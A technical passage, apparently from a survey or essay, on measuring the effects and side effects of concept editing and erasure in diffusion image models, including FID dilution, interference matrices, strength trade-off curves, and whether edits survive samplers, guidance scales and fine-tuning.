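The reference set also matters. Orgad and colleagues compared both models with real photographs, not with each other, and two models can be equally far from the photographs in different directions. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the two reported values limit how far apart the models can be. Their square roots are 3.56 and 3.48, so the FID between pictures from the original and edited models could be anywhere from almost 0, which would mean almost no change, to about 50, which would mean a large one.

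FID does react when an edit damages pictures more widely. *ReFACT* reports both measures for two editing methods on two datasets, and the unedited model's FID is 12.67 throughout:

| Method | Dataset | FID | Specificity | Specificity before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | TIMED | 12.10 | 75.95% | 95.68% |
| TIME | RoAD | 17.56 | 75.36% | 99.36% |
| ReFACT | TIMED | 12.48 | 79.18% | 95.68% |
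| ReFACT | RoAD | 12.47 | 95.44% | 99.36% |

TIME wasn't designed for the kind of edits in RoAD and had to be adapted. On that dataset it sometimes made the model produce incoherent pictures, and FID rose by almost 5 points. But TIME's specificity was about the same as on TIMED, where FID had shown no harm. ReFACT's FID was practically identical on the two datasets, although its specificity fell much further on TIMED. FID on general captions can reveal a badly damaged model, but these results don't support using it as a substitute for testing neighbours.

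### Rare concepts and swapped concepts

An edit can also remove a concept completely with almost no effect on the pooled statistic. Suppose one prompt in 100 asks for the concept, and the edited model draws ordinary pictures for those prompts instead. For simplicity, take a single feature with a standard deviation of 1, which averages 0 in ordinary pictures and 5 in pictures of the concept. On the affected prompts alone, the FID is $5^2 = 25$. Over all prompts, the average falls from 0.05 to 0 and the standard deviation from 1.117 to 1, so the FID is

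$$0.05^2 + 0.117^2 \approx 0.016 .$$

For MMD the dilution follows an exact rule. If the edit changes the pictures for a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts and leaves the rest alone,

$$\text{MMD}^2_{\text{pooled}} = \varepsilon^2\, \text{MMD}^2_{\text{affected}} .$$

At 1%, a CMMD of 10 on the affected prompts becomes 0.001 overall. Pooled recall would fall by about one point at most.

Using more pictures makes a loss easier to detect, but detecting the loss of a rare concept takes a very large number. In Chen's test, with 200 pictures per set, KID had an 88% detection rate when two of the ten classes, or 20% of the pictures, were lost. A concept in 1% of pictures is 20 times rarer, so its loss produces a squared distance about 400 times smaller. When the sets are this similar, the random error in an MMD estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of pictures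 per set, so detecting the loss equally often would take around 80,000 pictures per set. A hundred prompts that name the concept would reveal the same loss immediately.

Pooling pictures from different prompts can hide a change that affects every picture. In the test by Gaintseva and colleagues, plain steering turned horses into motorcycles and motorcycles into horses. If half the prompts asked for each and the swap were perfect, the edited model would produce the same overall set of pictures as the original. FID, MMD, precision and recall would show no change, because they compare the pictures without matching them to their prompts.

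### What a significant difference means

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain an observed distance. It shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If only a few shuffles in 1,000 give a distance as large as the real one, the two distributions probably differ. With paired samples, the shuffle should swap the labels within each pair. If there are several seeds per prompt, it should swap the labels for all of a prompt's pairs together.

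The null hypothesis in this test is that the two distributions are identical, which is rarely true after a model has been edited. An edit that turns dogs green should produce a significant difference, but so would one that turned them into static. With enough pictures, a barely visible change in contrast would also be significant. A significant result is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked. The size of the distance is more useful if the tester can compare it with a baseline, such as the distance between two sets of pictures that the original model generates from the same prompts with different seeds.

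Comparing within groups of prompts makes the result much easier to interpret. The tester calculates separate distances for prompts whose images should change, close neighbours and unrelated prompts. A successful edit should give a large distance in the first group and small distances in the other two. Horses and motorcycles would go in separate groups, so the swap would be obvious in both. A large distance in the first group doesn't show that the images changed correctly, so that group also needs a scorer for the intended concept.

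Chatthee and colleagues follow much of this approach in their 2026 study of concept erasure. They use CMMD to compare the edited model with the original on the same prompts, and report separate results for 5,000 general captions and for concepts close to the erased one. After erasing Barack Obama, for example, they test 50 other celebrities, including Will Smith. They chose CMMD over FID because it agrees better with human judgement and gives more stable estimates.

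The argument about stability seems stronger here. The general test uses 5,000 captions, far below the 20,000 pictures that Jayasumana and colleagues needed for FID, and tests of individual groups will usually be smaller still. The human ratings are only indirect support, because raters judged which picture looked better, while a preservation test measures whether the pictures have stayed the same.

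Even a group of 50 celebrities can hide a failure. If each had the same number of pictures and the erasure changed only one of them, the squared distance for the group would be 1/2,500 of that person's. For nudity and for intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, Chatthee and colleagues report results only for the general captions, because no standard set of neighbours exists, so those results have the same weakness as TIME's FID.

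### Edits that aim at a proportion

Some edits are meant to change how often something appears, without making it appear every time. Women appeared in only 4% of the original model's pictures of a CEO, and Orgad and colleagues wanted 50%. A single picture can't show whether such an edit succeeded, because half the pictures should still show men. An edit that made every CEO a woman would pass a test that checked each picture for a woman, but its results would be as unbalanced as those of a model that drew only men.

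Paired samples have the same limitation. They can show how many pictures changed from a man to a woman and how many changed the other way, but nothing determines which pictures should have changed.

Orgad and colleagues therefore score a whole set of pictures. If $F_p$ is the percentage of women in the pictures for profession $p$, the bias is

$$B_p = \frac{|F_p - 50|}{50},$$

which is 0 for an equal split and 1 if everyone has the same gender. For CEOs, the edit raised the share of women to 35.2% and reduced the bias from 0.93 to 0.30. With 24 pictures for each of five prompts, the 95% margin on that share is at least 8.5 points, so the edited model almost certainly still draws more men than women.

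Because the formula takes an absolute value, chance deviations in either direction count as bias, which raises the score in small samples. Orgad and colleagues calculated $B_p$ from 8 seeds at a time, or 40 pictures across the five prompts. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.13 on average at that sample size. The unedited model came close to this when prompts specified a man or a woman at random, with an average bias of 0.142 that is nearly all sampling error. The average of 0.28 after TIME's edits should therefore be compared with about 0.13 rather than with zero. When they edited all the professions together with a single penalty, the average was 0.48, not far below the unedited model's 0.57.

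Failing to find a significant difference from 50% doesn't establish balance either. With 24 pictures, any share of women between 29% and 71% is compatible with an equal split at the 5% level. A better test sets an acceptable range in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and requires the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. This takes at least 385 independent pictures, even if the observed share is exactly 50%.

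General statistics are poorly suited to this goal. FID measured against real photographs may get worse as the edit succeeds, if the photographs have the same imbalance the model had before the edit. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports FID alongside a fairness measure for a set of pictures. It also reports the CLIP similarity between original and edited pictures, which would be highest if the edit did nothing.

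A better reference is a set of images from the original model, with half the prompts asking for a female CEO and half for a male one. If the edited model draws a share $f$ of women and its men and women look like those in the reference, the squared MMD is $(f - 0.5)^2$ times the squared MMD between the women and the men. At 60% women, that factor is only 0.01, so counting the women and men is a better way to check the proportion. MMD is more useful for checking whether the women and men look as they did when the original model was prompted for them, for instance whether the edited model's female CEOs are all much younger.

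The tester also has to decide which groups of images the proportion should hold for. A model that drew only female nurses and only male CEOs could have an equal split overall, so each profession needs its own count. If the aim is for every prompt to be balanced, each prompt needs its own count too, because the share of women can differ greatly between prompts for the same profession.

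## What else did the edit change?

A model that can no longer draw any handheld object would pass every test for whether it still draws guns. *Beyond Text Prompts* reports that Co-Erasing, a method that uses reference pictures as well as text, got a perfect score on the basic test for removing guns but also made the model worse at drawing other handheld objects. A score for how well it still drew cameras fell from 92.5% to 39.7%, and the scores for phones and umbrellas fell to 53.1% and 55.6%. The paper's own method also got a perfect score on the basic gun test, and it kept the camera score at 92.1%.

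As with TIME, tests on general captions barely revealed the damage. Co-Erasing and UCE had the same CLIP score on these captions and almost the same FID (35.9 and 35.6), although UCE kept cameras at 87.3%.

### The interference matrix

Benitez Pereira and colleagues call this kind of damage interference and define it for pairs of concepts. Let $q_j(\theta)$ measure how well a model with weights $\theta$ draws concept $j$, for example as the share of its pictures in which a scorer recognises $j$. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_i$ the model after an edit to concept $i$, the interference from $i$ to $j$ is

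$$I_{ij} = q_j(\theta_0) - q_j(\theta_i).$$

A positive value means that the edit made concept $j$ worse. Testing every pair gives a matrix like this one, with invented numbers:

| Erased concept | Wolf | Husky | Bus | Oboe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Husky | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Bus | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Oboe | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Each row shows the effect of one edit on all the concepts, and each column shows the effect of all the edits on one concept. The diagonal shows the intended effects, and every other cell should be zero. Erasing the wolf damages the husky much more than erasing the husky damages the wolf. Every edit damages the oboe, which suggests that the model's knowledge of oboes was weak to begin with. A tester who looked only at the wolf row might think that wolves and oboes were connected.

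A matrix for $n$ concepts takes $n$ edits and $n^2$ sets of pictures, so the work grows quickly. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes a small version, with 13 erased concepts and ten pictures of each of the other 12 from every edited model. STEREO, which trains the model against prompts meant to bring the erased concept back, was one of the two methods that interfered most with the other concepts. Ten pictures per cell are enough to detect damage this large, but not damage that is much smaller.

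### Nine matrices of 100 concepts

I-CARE, a far larger study by Benitez Pereira and colleagues, covers 900 edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one for each combination of three methods and 300 concepts (100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes). Each version generated pictures of all 100 concepts in its set, making 360,000 pictures in total. Because no concept in a set contains another, a perfect erasure would leave every cell off the diagonal at zero.

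The three methods are UCE, SPARE (which fine-tunes the model to draw a replacement) and MUNBa (which treats erasing and preserving as two sides in a bargaining game). UCE did the least damage to the other 99 concepts, measured by the average fall in their CLIP scores. SPARE did more, and MUNBa did so much more than either that the chart uses a logarithmic scale. A few of the models edited with MUNBa produced only noise, and the researchers could not identify why.

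The gap between UCE and SPARE is hard to interpret because some of SPARE's damage was deliberate. Benitez Pereira and colleagues had SPARE replace people with a child and dog breeds with a cat to make interference easier to see, and this worked. After they replaced the tennis player Lleyton Hewitt with a child, some other athletes came out as children or with childlike features.

One suggested test for an edit that replaces a dog breed with a cat is to run a cat detector on the breeds that should have stayed the same. A terrier with slightly feline ears, for example, might lose very little CLIP score but could still set off the detector.

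Damage also tended to stay within groups. With SPARE, erasing a sports scene did the most harm to other sports scenes, and erasing a non-sports scene did the most harm to other non-sports scenes. Among people, erasing a politician did the most harm to other politicians, and erasing an athlete to other athletes, but erasing an artist did not harm other artists significantly more than it harmed non-artists.

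### Can similarity predict the damage?

Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested whether similarity predicts which other concepts an edit affects most. They measured similarity in four ways: by the concepts' names in CLIP, their pictures in an image-recognition network called DINOv2, the activations they produce in the model's cross-attention layers, and their annotated attributes. No measure worked well across all the tasks and methods, and a regression that combined them did no better than the best one alone. A tester therefore can't rely on these measures to skip most of the matrix and check only a concept's nearest neighbours.

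One of the stronger relationships was for scenes erased with SPARE. The correlation between the similarity of two scenes' names and how closely the pictures still resembled the originals was −0.278, so similar scenes tended to change more. But similarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation among the 9,900 pairs (r² = 0.077).

The true relationship is probably stronger than this, because some of the variation is noise that no measure could predict. Each cell uses four seeds, and for people and scenes, the seeds used before and after the edit were different.

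Similarity did much better at a narrower task. For each scene erased with SPARE, the researchers checked whether the scene with the most similar activations was among the five with the largest falls in CLIP score. This was true in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The count was lower for people and breeds, and for MUNBa it was barely above chance overall.

These results are compatible. Most of the 9,900 pairs probably changed very little, and a correlation over all of them depends heavily on small differences among those pairs. The narrower test covers only the largest changes. The nearest neighbour was among the five worst in 56 of 100 cases and outside them in the other 44, so it is worth testing, but not on its own.

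In a single edit, damage can follow similarity much more or less closely than it does on average. When UCE erased the giant schnauzer, the four most damaged breeds were the four that looked most like it, and two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, lost more CLIP score than the schnauzer. When SPARE replaced an indoor ice rink with the moon, the worst damage was to hockey arenas, ski slopes, wrestling rings, velodromes and boxing rings. Waterfalls and oil refineries scored as more similar to the ice rink than boxing rings did, but were damaged less.

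#### Why NetFive gives a clearer pattern

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports a much neater result on NetFive, a set of 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. A picture counts as showing a concept if the concept is among an ImageNet classifier's top five predictions. After the English springer, a breed of spaniel, was erased, the classifier no longer detected it in any picture. It also detected the other dogs clearly less often, while results for almost every concept outside the group stayed the same.

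The same pattern held for the other erased concepts and in a newer version of Stable Diffusion. The matrix was also asymmetric, so the harm that erasing concept A did to concept B did not indicate how much erasing B would harm A.

NetFive and I-CARE seem to give conflicting results on whether similarity matters, but they test it differently. In NetFive, similarity only has to separate dogs from fire engines, whereas I-CARE's 100 concepts are all dogs, so similarity has to predict which of them the edit will damage. Similarity seems to be good at identifying the broad group of concepts an edit will affect, but bad at ranking the concepts within that group. NetFive's cells are also far less noisy, because each uses 500 pictures, compared with four in I-CARE.

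Two concepts, "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "oboe", broke NetFive's pattern by getting worse after every erasure, including those of Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The original model drew them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In the newer model, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector".

This is probably because pictures of a weakly drawn concept are already close to the point where the classifier stops recognising it, so a small disturbance is enough to make many of them unrecognisable to it. Testing a few such concepts would therefore be a sensitive way to detect general damage. However, if one test set had more of them than another, comparing the two sets' averages would be misleading.

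The results also depend on what replaces the erased concept. Replacing it with a synonym did the least damage but barely erased anything. Replacing it with something unrelated did about as much damage as replacing it with an empty prompt. A close relative worked best, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer. An interference score therefore applies to a method with a particular replacement, and two tests of the same method may not be comparable if the replacements differ.

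### Neighbours that the edit was told to protect

Many methods take a list of concepts, or a set of pictures, that the edit should preserve. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested how much this matters by erasing "football field" with SPARE several times, changing only the pictures to be kept. In one run these showed only sports scenes, and in another they showed only scenes unrelated to sport. The table gives the change in CLIP score, where a negative number means that the pictures match their prompt less well:

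| Scene | Sports scenes kept | No sports scenes kept | Default set kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (erased) | −15.22 | −14.63 | −9.91 |
| Indoor basketball court | −0.08 | −15.52 | −12.41 |
| Outdoor basketball court | +0.14 | −15.89 | −12.99 |
| Indoor tennis court | −1.58 | −15.58 | −6.30 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −0.36 | −14.64 | −7.18 |
| Average of five other scenes | −1.09 | −0.32 | +0.20 |

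The football field lost almost the same amount in the first two runs, so the edits were about equally strong. But the indoor basketball court lost 0.08 points in one and 15.52 in the other. When the edit had no sports scenes to preserve, it damaged all four courts at least as much as the football field, so in effect it erased sports grounds in general. These results cover only one target and one method, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

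A tester who had only the first run, and used basketball and tennis courts as controls, would conclude that the edit was almost perfectly specific. That test would show that the protection worked for the listed scenes, but it would provide very little evidence about unlisted neighbours, many of which users will request. A test of specificity therefore also needs neighbours that the edit didn't protect.

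In the default run, however, including a concept among the pictures to be kept may not have protected it. Under I-CARE's rules, those pictures should cover all the other concepts in the set. If the default set followed these rules, it included basketball courts, which still lost more than the football field did. Perhaps a few courts among 99 scenes had too little influence on the training. If the rules were followed, I-CARE's matrices would also mostly describe concepts that the methods were trying to preserve, and the damage to unlisted concepts may be worse.

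The table leaves out the case that testers will usually face, in which the edit protects some close neighbours but not others. For example, they may need to know whether a volleyball court survives when the kept pictures include basketball and tennis courts. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) uses a suitable design for testing this. It divides 80 everyday concepts from MS-COCO into two halves, protects one half during the edit and tests the other, which hardly changed.

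That is encouraging, but most everyday objects are only distantly related to any given target. In the football experiment, scenes unrelated to sport lost only about one point even when the edit did nothing to protect them. A held-out set of distant concepts will usually pass whether or not the edit protects them.

It would be better to apply the same split to close neighbours. The tester lists them, divides the list at random, gives one half to whoever makes the edit and withholds the other. Reporting results for the two halves separately shows how far the protection spreads. A tester who receives a finished edit can't do this, but can ask for the list of protected concepts and choose controls that aren't on it.

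The list of neighbours to test should include more than related words. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also tested concepts that look alike and concepts that usually come as a pair, and found that erasure methods had trouble with all three kinds. Someone thinking only about meaning could easily leave cameras and umbrellas off the list for "gun".

### When the edits share an ingredient

Some of the worst damage may be to a concept more general than any neighbour of the erased one. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) erase a concept by finding the activations that stand out when a prompt contains it and replacing them with activations from harmless prompts. When they erased several kinds of unsafe content together, they noticed that the model "almost ceased generating human figures", which had not happened when they erased nudity alone.

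They support the observation with sample pictures but no count, so it isn't clear how rare people became. Their explanation is that more targets mean more replaced activations. The combined edit replaces every activation that any single edit would have replaced. Sexual content, violence and self-harm all involve people, so the activations for drawing people were plausibly among those replaced.

After the combined edit, a detector flagged between 3% and 9% of pictures in each category, compared with 36% to 55% for the unedited model. As with RECE, some of this improvement may be because people are missing from the pictures. Counting the people in pictures from harmless prompts, such as "a nurse talking to a patient", would help to settle this.

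A matrix of single erasures might not reveal the problem, because each row covers only one edit. A model with several edits needs its own row, with columns for whatever the targets have in common.

Sun and colleagues also show that the effect on other objects depends on which object is erased. Their main comparison covers four erasures (church, tench, French horn and garbage truck). After each one, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects in their set was 78% to 85% of what it had been. The appendix adds six more erasures, for which the figure ranged from 39%, for the cassette player, to 70%. The average is 82% for the first four and 70% for all ten.

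None of these scores would detect a loss of variety. *TILDE* (2026) points out that some erasure methods can make a model's pictures on harmless prompts less varied. If every request for a dog produced the same labrador on the same lawn, the scorer would still find a dog each time, and the measured interference would be zero. The tester can check for this by measuring how much pictures from the same prompt differ between seeds, before and after the edit.

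### Comparing methods at equal strength

Most methods have a setting that makes the edit stronger, and a stronger edit usually does more damage. In *ActErase*, raising one threshold from 0.01 to 0.03 reduced the remaining nudity from 1.9% to 0.4%, but FID on general captions rose from 16.7 to 55.1. Because one setting can change the damage this much, a comparison of damage between methods is only fair if they achieve about the same intended effect.

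Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried to do this for people and scenes by adjusting SPARE and MUNBa by hand until they matched UCE on five concepts. The match didn't hold up well on the full sets, where the methods still differed in how much they erased and how much they damaged. MUNBa's lead in damage is too large to dismiss, but little can be concluded from its exact size.

An alternative is to run each method at several strengths and plot the unintended change against the intended one. Researchers who edit faces with GANs have done this for years. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency, which works with a classifier's logits, its raw scores before it turns them into probabilities. The tester takes faces without the target attribute $t$, such as grey hair, and pushes each one until its logit for that attribute has risen by a set amount. The measure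 is then the average change in the other attributes:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)},$$

where $A$ is the set of attributes, $\Delta l_i$ the change in the logit for attribute $i$, and $\sigma(l_i)$ the standard deviation of that logit over many generated pictures. The division puts attributes with different ranges on the same scale.

*SC2GAN* (2023) plots side effects as a curve against the change in the target attribute. It moves each face along the edit direction in nine equal steps and records the change in the target and in the other attributes at every step. It then groups the results by how far the target has moved, in bands a quarter of a standard deviation wide, and averages the side effect in each band. Readers can then compare two methods at the same amount of target change, even if their strength settings have nothing in common.

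Measuring side effects across the full range of edit strengths matters because they may not grow in proportion to the intended change. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) found that moving further along linear directions for age caused more changes to gender and glasses. A comparison based on small changes in age would have missed most of these side effects.

The same plot works for erasure, with the share of the concept removed on one axis and the loss on held-out neighbours on the other. Here is an invented example with two methods at three settings:

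| Setting | Method A: removed | Method A: neighbours lost | Method B: removed | Method B: neighbours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 2 points | 70% | 6 points |
| Default | 80% | 5 points | 90% | 9 points |
| Strong | 95% | 15 points | 98% | 12 points |

Method A seems to do less damage at the default settings, but which method is better depends on how much of the concept must be removed. To remove 80%, A loses 5 points and B about 7.5. To remove 90%, B loses 9 points and A would lose about 12, estimated from the results at its default and strong settings.

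For a single concept, there may be no gradual curve to plot. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports tests that blended the weights of the original and edited models in different proportions. A classifier recognised the concept in nearly every picture for most of the range, then in none once the blend passed a certain point. That point varied between concepts, so an average over many of them could still change smoothly. For one concept, it is better to find the weakest setting that erases it and measure the damage there, since a stronger setting would add damage for no benefit.

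#### Is some damage unavoidable?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that when concepts overlap, no method can do well at both erasing a concept robustly and preserving its neighbours. They treat each concept as a region in the model's activation space, and prove that any robust erasure must damage other concepts by an amount that grows with the overlap. None of the 13 methods they tested did well at both. STEREO almost entirely stopped the erased concept from returning under indirect prompts, but reduced the generation of neighbours by more than 75%. Other methods preserved the neighbours but allowed the erased concept to return.

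The theorem is about erasure that also holds under indirect prompts, but the football experiment tested prompts that named the football field directly. It is therefore not a clear counterexample, even though the basketball courts survived an edit that strongly affected the football field. The protected model might still draw a football field for "a stadium on the day of the cup final". If so, an edit may look both strong and harmless only because nobody tested it on harder prompts. The horizontal axis of the curve should therefore cover paraphrases and sub-types as well as the concept's name.

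A curve also helps distinguish a better method from a weaker edit. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) proposes an addition to existing erasure methods. With Receler, it raised accuracy on the objects to be kept from 72.5% to 79.9%, while the erased object still appeared in less than 1% of pictures. That is a real improvement, because the erasure stayed about as strong. With another method, EAP, preservation improved by 1.2 points, but the erasure error rose from 0 to 1.1%. The paper presents this as a worthwhile trade-off, and it may be, but reducing the strength of the original EAP might have produced the same gain.

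## Does the result still hold after further training, or on another model?

A test result describes one set of weights under one set of conditions. The notation $G_\theta(p, s)$ omits some of those conditions, such as the sampler and the guidance scale, which also affect the picture. The measured change $\Delta$ may differ if someone alters these settings, trains the edited model further, or uses the same editing method on another base model.

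### The sampler and the guidance scale

The sampler turns the network's noise predictions into denoising steps. A stochastic sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step, which a deterministic one does not. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports that models edited with UCE and ESD produced the erased concept close to 0% of the time with the usual deterministic sampler. With DDPM, a standard stochastic sampler, a classifier recognised the concept in 17% of the pictures for UCE and in 13% and 20% for two versions of ESD.

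The true effect could be smaller, because the DDPM row may count only the best of 24 pictures per prompt, as another row of the same table does, and this would inflate the rate. Even so, rerunning part of a test with a second sampler takes little effort.

The guidance scale $g$ matters for a different reason. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the sampler uses

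$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + g\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Suppose an erasure shrinks the concept's share of the difference to a tenth of its original size. At $g = 7.5$, a common default, the remaining push towards the concept is 0.75 times the original difference. At $g = 15$ it is 1.5 times, which is more than the unedited model gets at $g = 1$. This is only a rough guide because the network isn't linear, but it shows how an erasure could pass a test at the default setting and fail when a user turns the guidance up.

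### Fine-tuning after the edit

People who download a model often train it further, for example to draw in a particular style. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested whether edits survive this. They used UCE to balance the genders shown for six professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-schnell. They also used ReFACT to make 90 edits from RoAD, 49 to appearances and 41 to roles, in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL. (UCE often reduced SDXL's pictures to noise, so they left that combination out.)

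They then fine-tuned the edited models in up to four ways. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it, $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of the matrix's columns separately. These three methods were trained on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto. The fourth, DreamBooth, teaches the model a particular object or pet from three to five photographs.

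Fine-tuning can change how often a concept appears even in a model that nobody has edited. The design therefore includes a model with the fine-tuning but not the edit. If $q$ is the prevalence of the concept, the effect of an erasure after fine-tuning is

$$q(\text{fine-tuned}) - q(\text{edited, then fine-tuned}),$$

and the tester compares this with $q(\text{original}) - q(\text{edited})$. He and colleagues mostly compare the edited model before and after fine-tuning instead, and conclude that edits generally fail to persist. Their own numbers are more mixed.

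#### Gender balance

These are the average gender scores for the six professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Further training | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 |

He and colleagues define the score as the distance from an equal split, so 0 is perfect balance. By that definition, the edit improved the score by 0.22, and most of the improvement survived fine-tuning, after which it was still between 0.16 and 0.28. They describe the change for teachers after LoRA, from 0.53 to 0.24, as the most severe degradation, although a fall in this score should be an improvement.

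The numbers may be shares of the stereotypical gender rather than distances from balance. After the edit, all six professions scored between 0.50 and 0.63, which would be a poor result if these were distances. If they are shares, the average distance from an equal split was 29 percentage points before the edit, 5 after it, and 10 to 14 after further training. Further training would then have undone some of the edit, but the models would still have been much better balanced than those fine-tuned without it, which were 21 to 29 points from an equal split.

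With 30 pictures per profession, the 95% margin of error on an equal split is 18 points either way, which is too wide to rank the four kinds of fine-tuning. DreamBooth seemed to preserve the edit best, but He and colleagues describe it as freezing all the model's weights and learning only a new placeholder word. If so, it couldn't have undone the edit, and the changes they measured after DreamBooth are mostly noise. CLIP, which scored the pictures, may also be worse at distinguishing men from women in manga drawings than in photographs.

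#### Appearances and roles

ReFACT's edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 survived further training in most pictures. Their efficacy was 82% to 84% after LoRA, depending on the rank and the type of edit, and 75% to 82% after DoRA.

In SDXL, efficacy after fine-tuning was only 17% to 49%. The edits were weaker in SDXL to begin with, and He and colleagues had to find their own settings for ReFACT on that model. A low figure after fine-tuning is evidence that an edit failed to persist only if the edit worked beforehand, so these figures don't establish a much larger loss in SDXL.

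#### Unsafe content

For unsafe content, they drew 50 prompts from I2P and had people label the pictures. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter replaces any picture it considers unsafe with a black one, so the right-hand columns below add the blocked pictures to those that the raters called unsafe:

| Model and further training | Unsafe, no edit | Unsafe, edited | Unsafe or blocked, no edit | Unsafe or blocked, edited |
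|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, none | 10 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| SD 1.4, full | 8 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| SD 1.4, LoRA | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| SD 1.4, DoRA | 6 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| FLUX, none | 11 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| FLUX, fine-tuned | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Full fine-tuning removed the benefit of the edit if only the raters' judgements are counted. If the blocked pictures are also counted, the edit kept all of its benefit after full fine-tuning and DoRA, and lost some only after LoRA. The second count seems fairer, because the filter blocked ten pictures from the fully fine-tuned model without the edit and none from the one with it. But the filter also makes mistakes, so the true effect may be somewhere between the two counts.

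FLUX had no blocked pictures to complicate the count, and the edit's benefit there fell from eight pictures to two after fine-tuning. This is the clearest sign of a lost edit in the study, though with 50 prompts each count has a margin of error of several pictures. He and colleagues also say that 12 of the 43 safe FLUX pictures changed label after fine-tuning. That can't be right if 40 were safe afterwards, because 31 would have stayed safe and only seven others could have become safe.

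They also cite as evidence the similar FID scores of the edited and unedited models after fine-tuning. But in the gender experiment, the edit alone barely changed FID (from 40.1 to 37.8), while LoRA alone raised it to 71.4 by changing the style. Similar scores after fine-tuning therefore give no evidence about whether the edit survived.

#### Which weights moved

Fine-tuning can only overwrite an edit directly if it changes the same weights. ReFACT edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. He and colleagues say in one place that LoRA and DoRA changed only the text encoder, and in another that the text encoder stayed frozen. Either way, one of the two edits was in weights that LoRA and DoRA never changed. They recommend UCE as the more robust method, but the comparison is weak because of this contradiction and because the two methods had different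 tasks.

When fine-tuning changes the edited layer, its effect on the edit should depend on the training data. Under plain gradient descent, as with TIME's update, each training input shifts the output for an edited word in proportion to the overlap between their embeddings, so inputs unlike the edited word hardly affect it. Fine-tuning on pictures of manga characters should therefore weaken an edit about people more than one about telephones. He and colleagues' results don't settle this, since the role edits also concern people and held up about as well as the appearance edits. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same edited model, one on captions that mention closely related concepts and the other on captions that don't.

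An edit may also fade gradually. In one example, He and colleagues used a prompt for a man without clothes to generate a picture after every 100 steps of DoRA training. By step 800 the man was topless, and the manga style appeared at about the same time. A series like this, with many prompts and a count at each step, would show how much training an edit can withstand.

### Steering away from a concept, or losing the ability to draw it

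*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* proposes two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate images of the concept, however it is steered.

ESD is an example of avoidance. Kim and colleagues write its training target as

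$$\epsilon_\theta(z, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z, \varnothing)\big],$$

where $z$ is the half-finished picture, $c$ the concept's prompt, $\varnothing$ an empty prompt and $\eta$ the strength. The edited model learns to respond to the concept's name by moving the opposite way. Nothing in the target concerns what the model does when the name is absent. Gradient ascent is closer to removal, because it runs ordinary training backwards on pictures of the concept to make them less likely.

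These are some of the results for ten objects and three artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ordinary prompts:

| Method | Erased concept recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |

(ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u the denoising network. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.)

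Only the second column separates the two mechanisms. In the first, ESD-u, which the paper classes as avoidance, left less of the concept than Task Vector, which it places nearer removal. In the second, the unedited model drew the other concepts recognisably about 78% of the time. UCE lowered that rate by roughly 3 points and STEREO by roughly 25. Heavy damage to other concepts doesn't prove removal, though, since a clumsy edit could ruin them and still leave the erased one intact.

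Deliberate searches for inputs can bring back concepts that ordinary prompts no longer produce. In this study, such searches succeeded more often against the avoidance methods.

#### Tracing the outputs as the edit grows stronger

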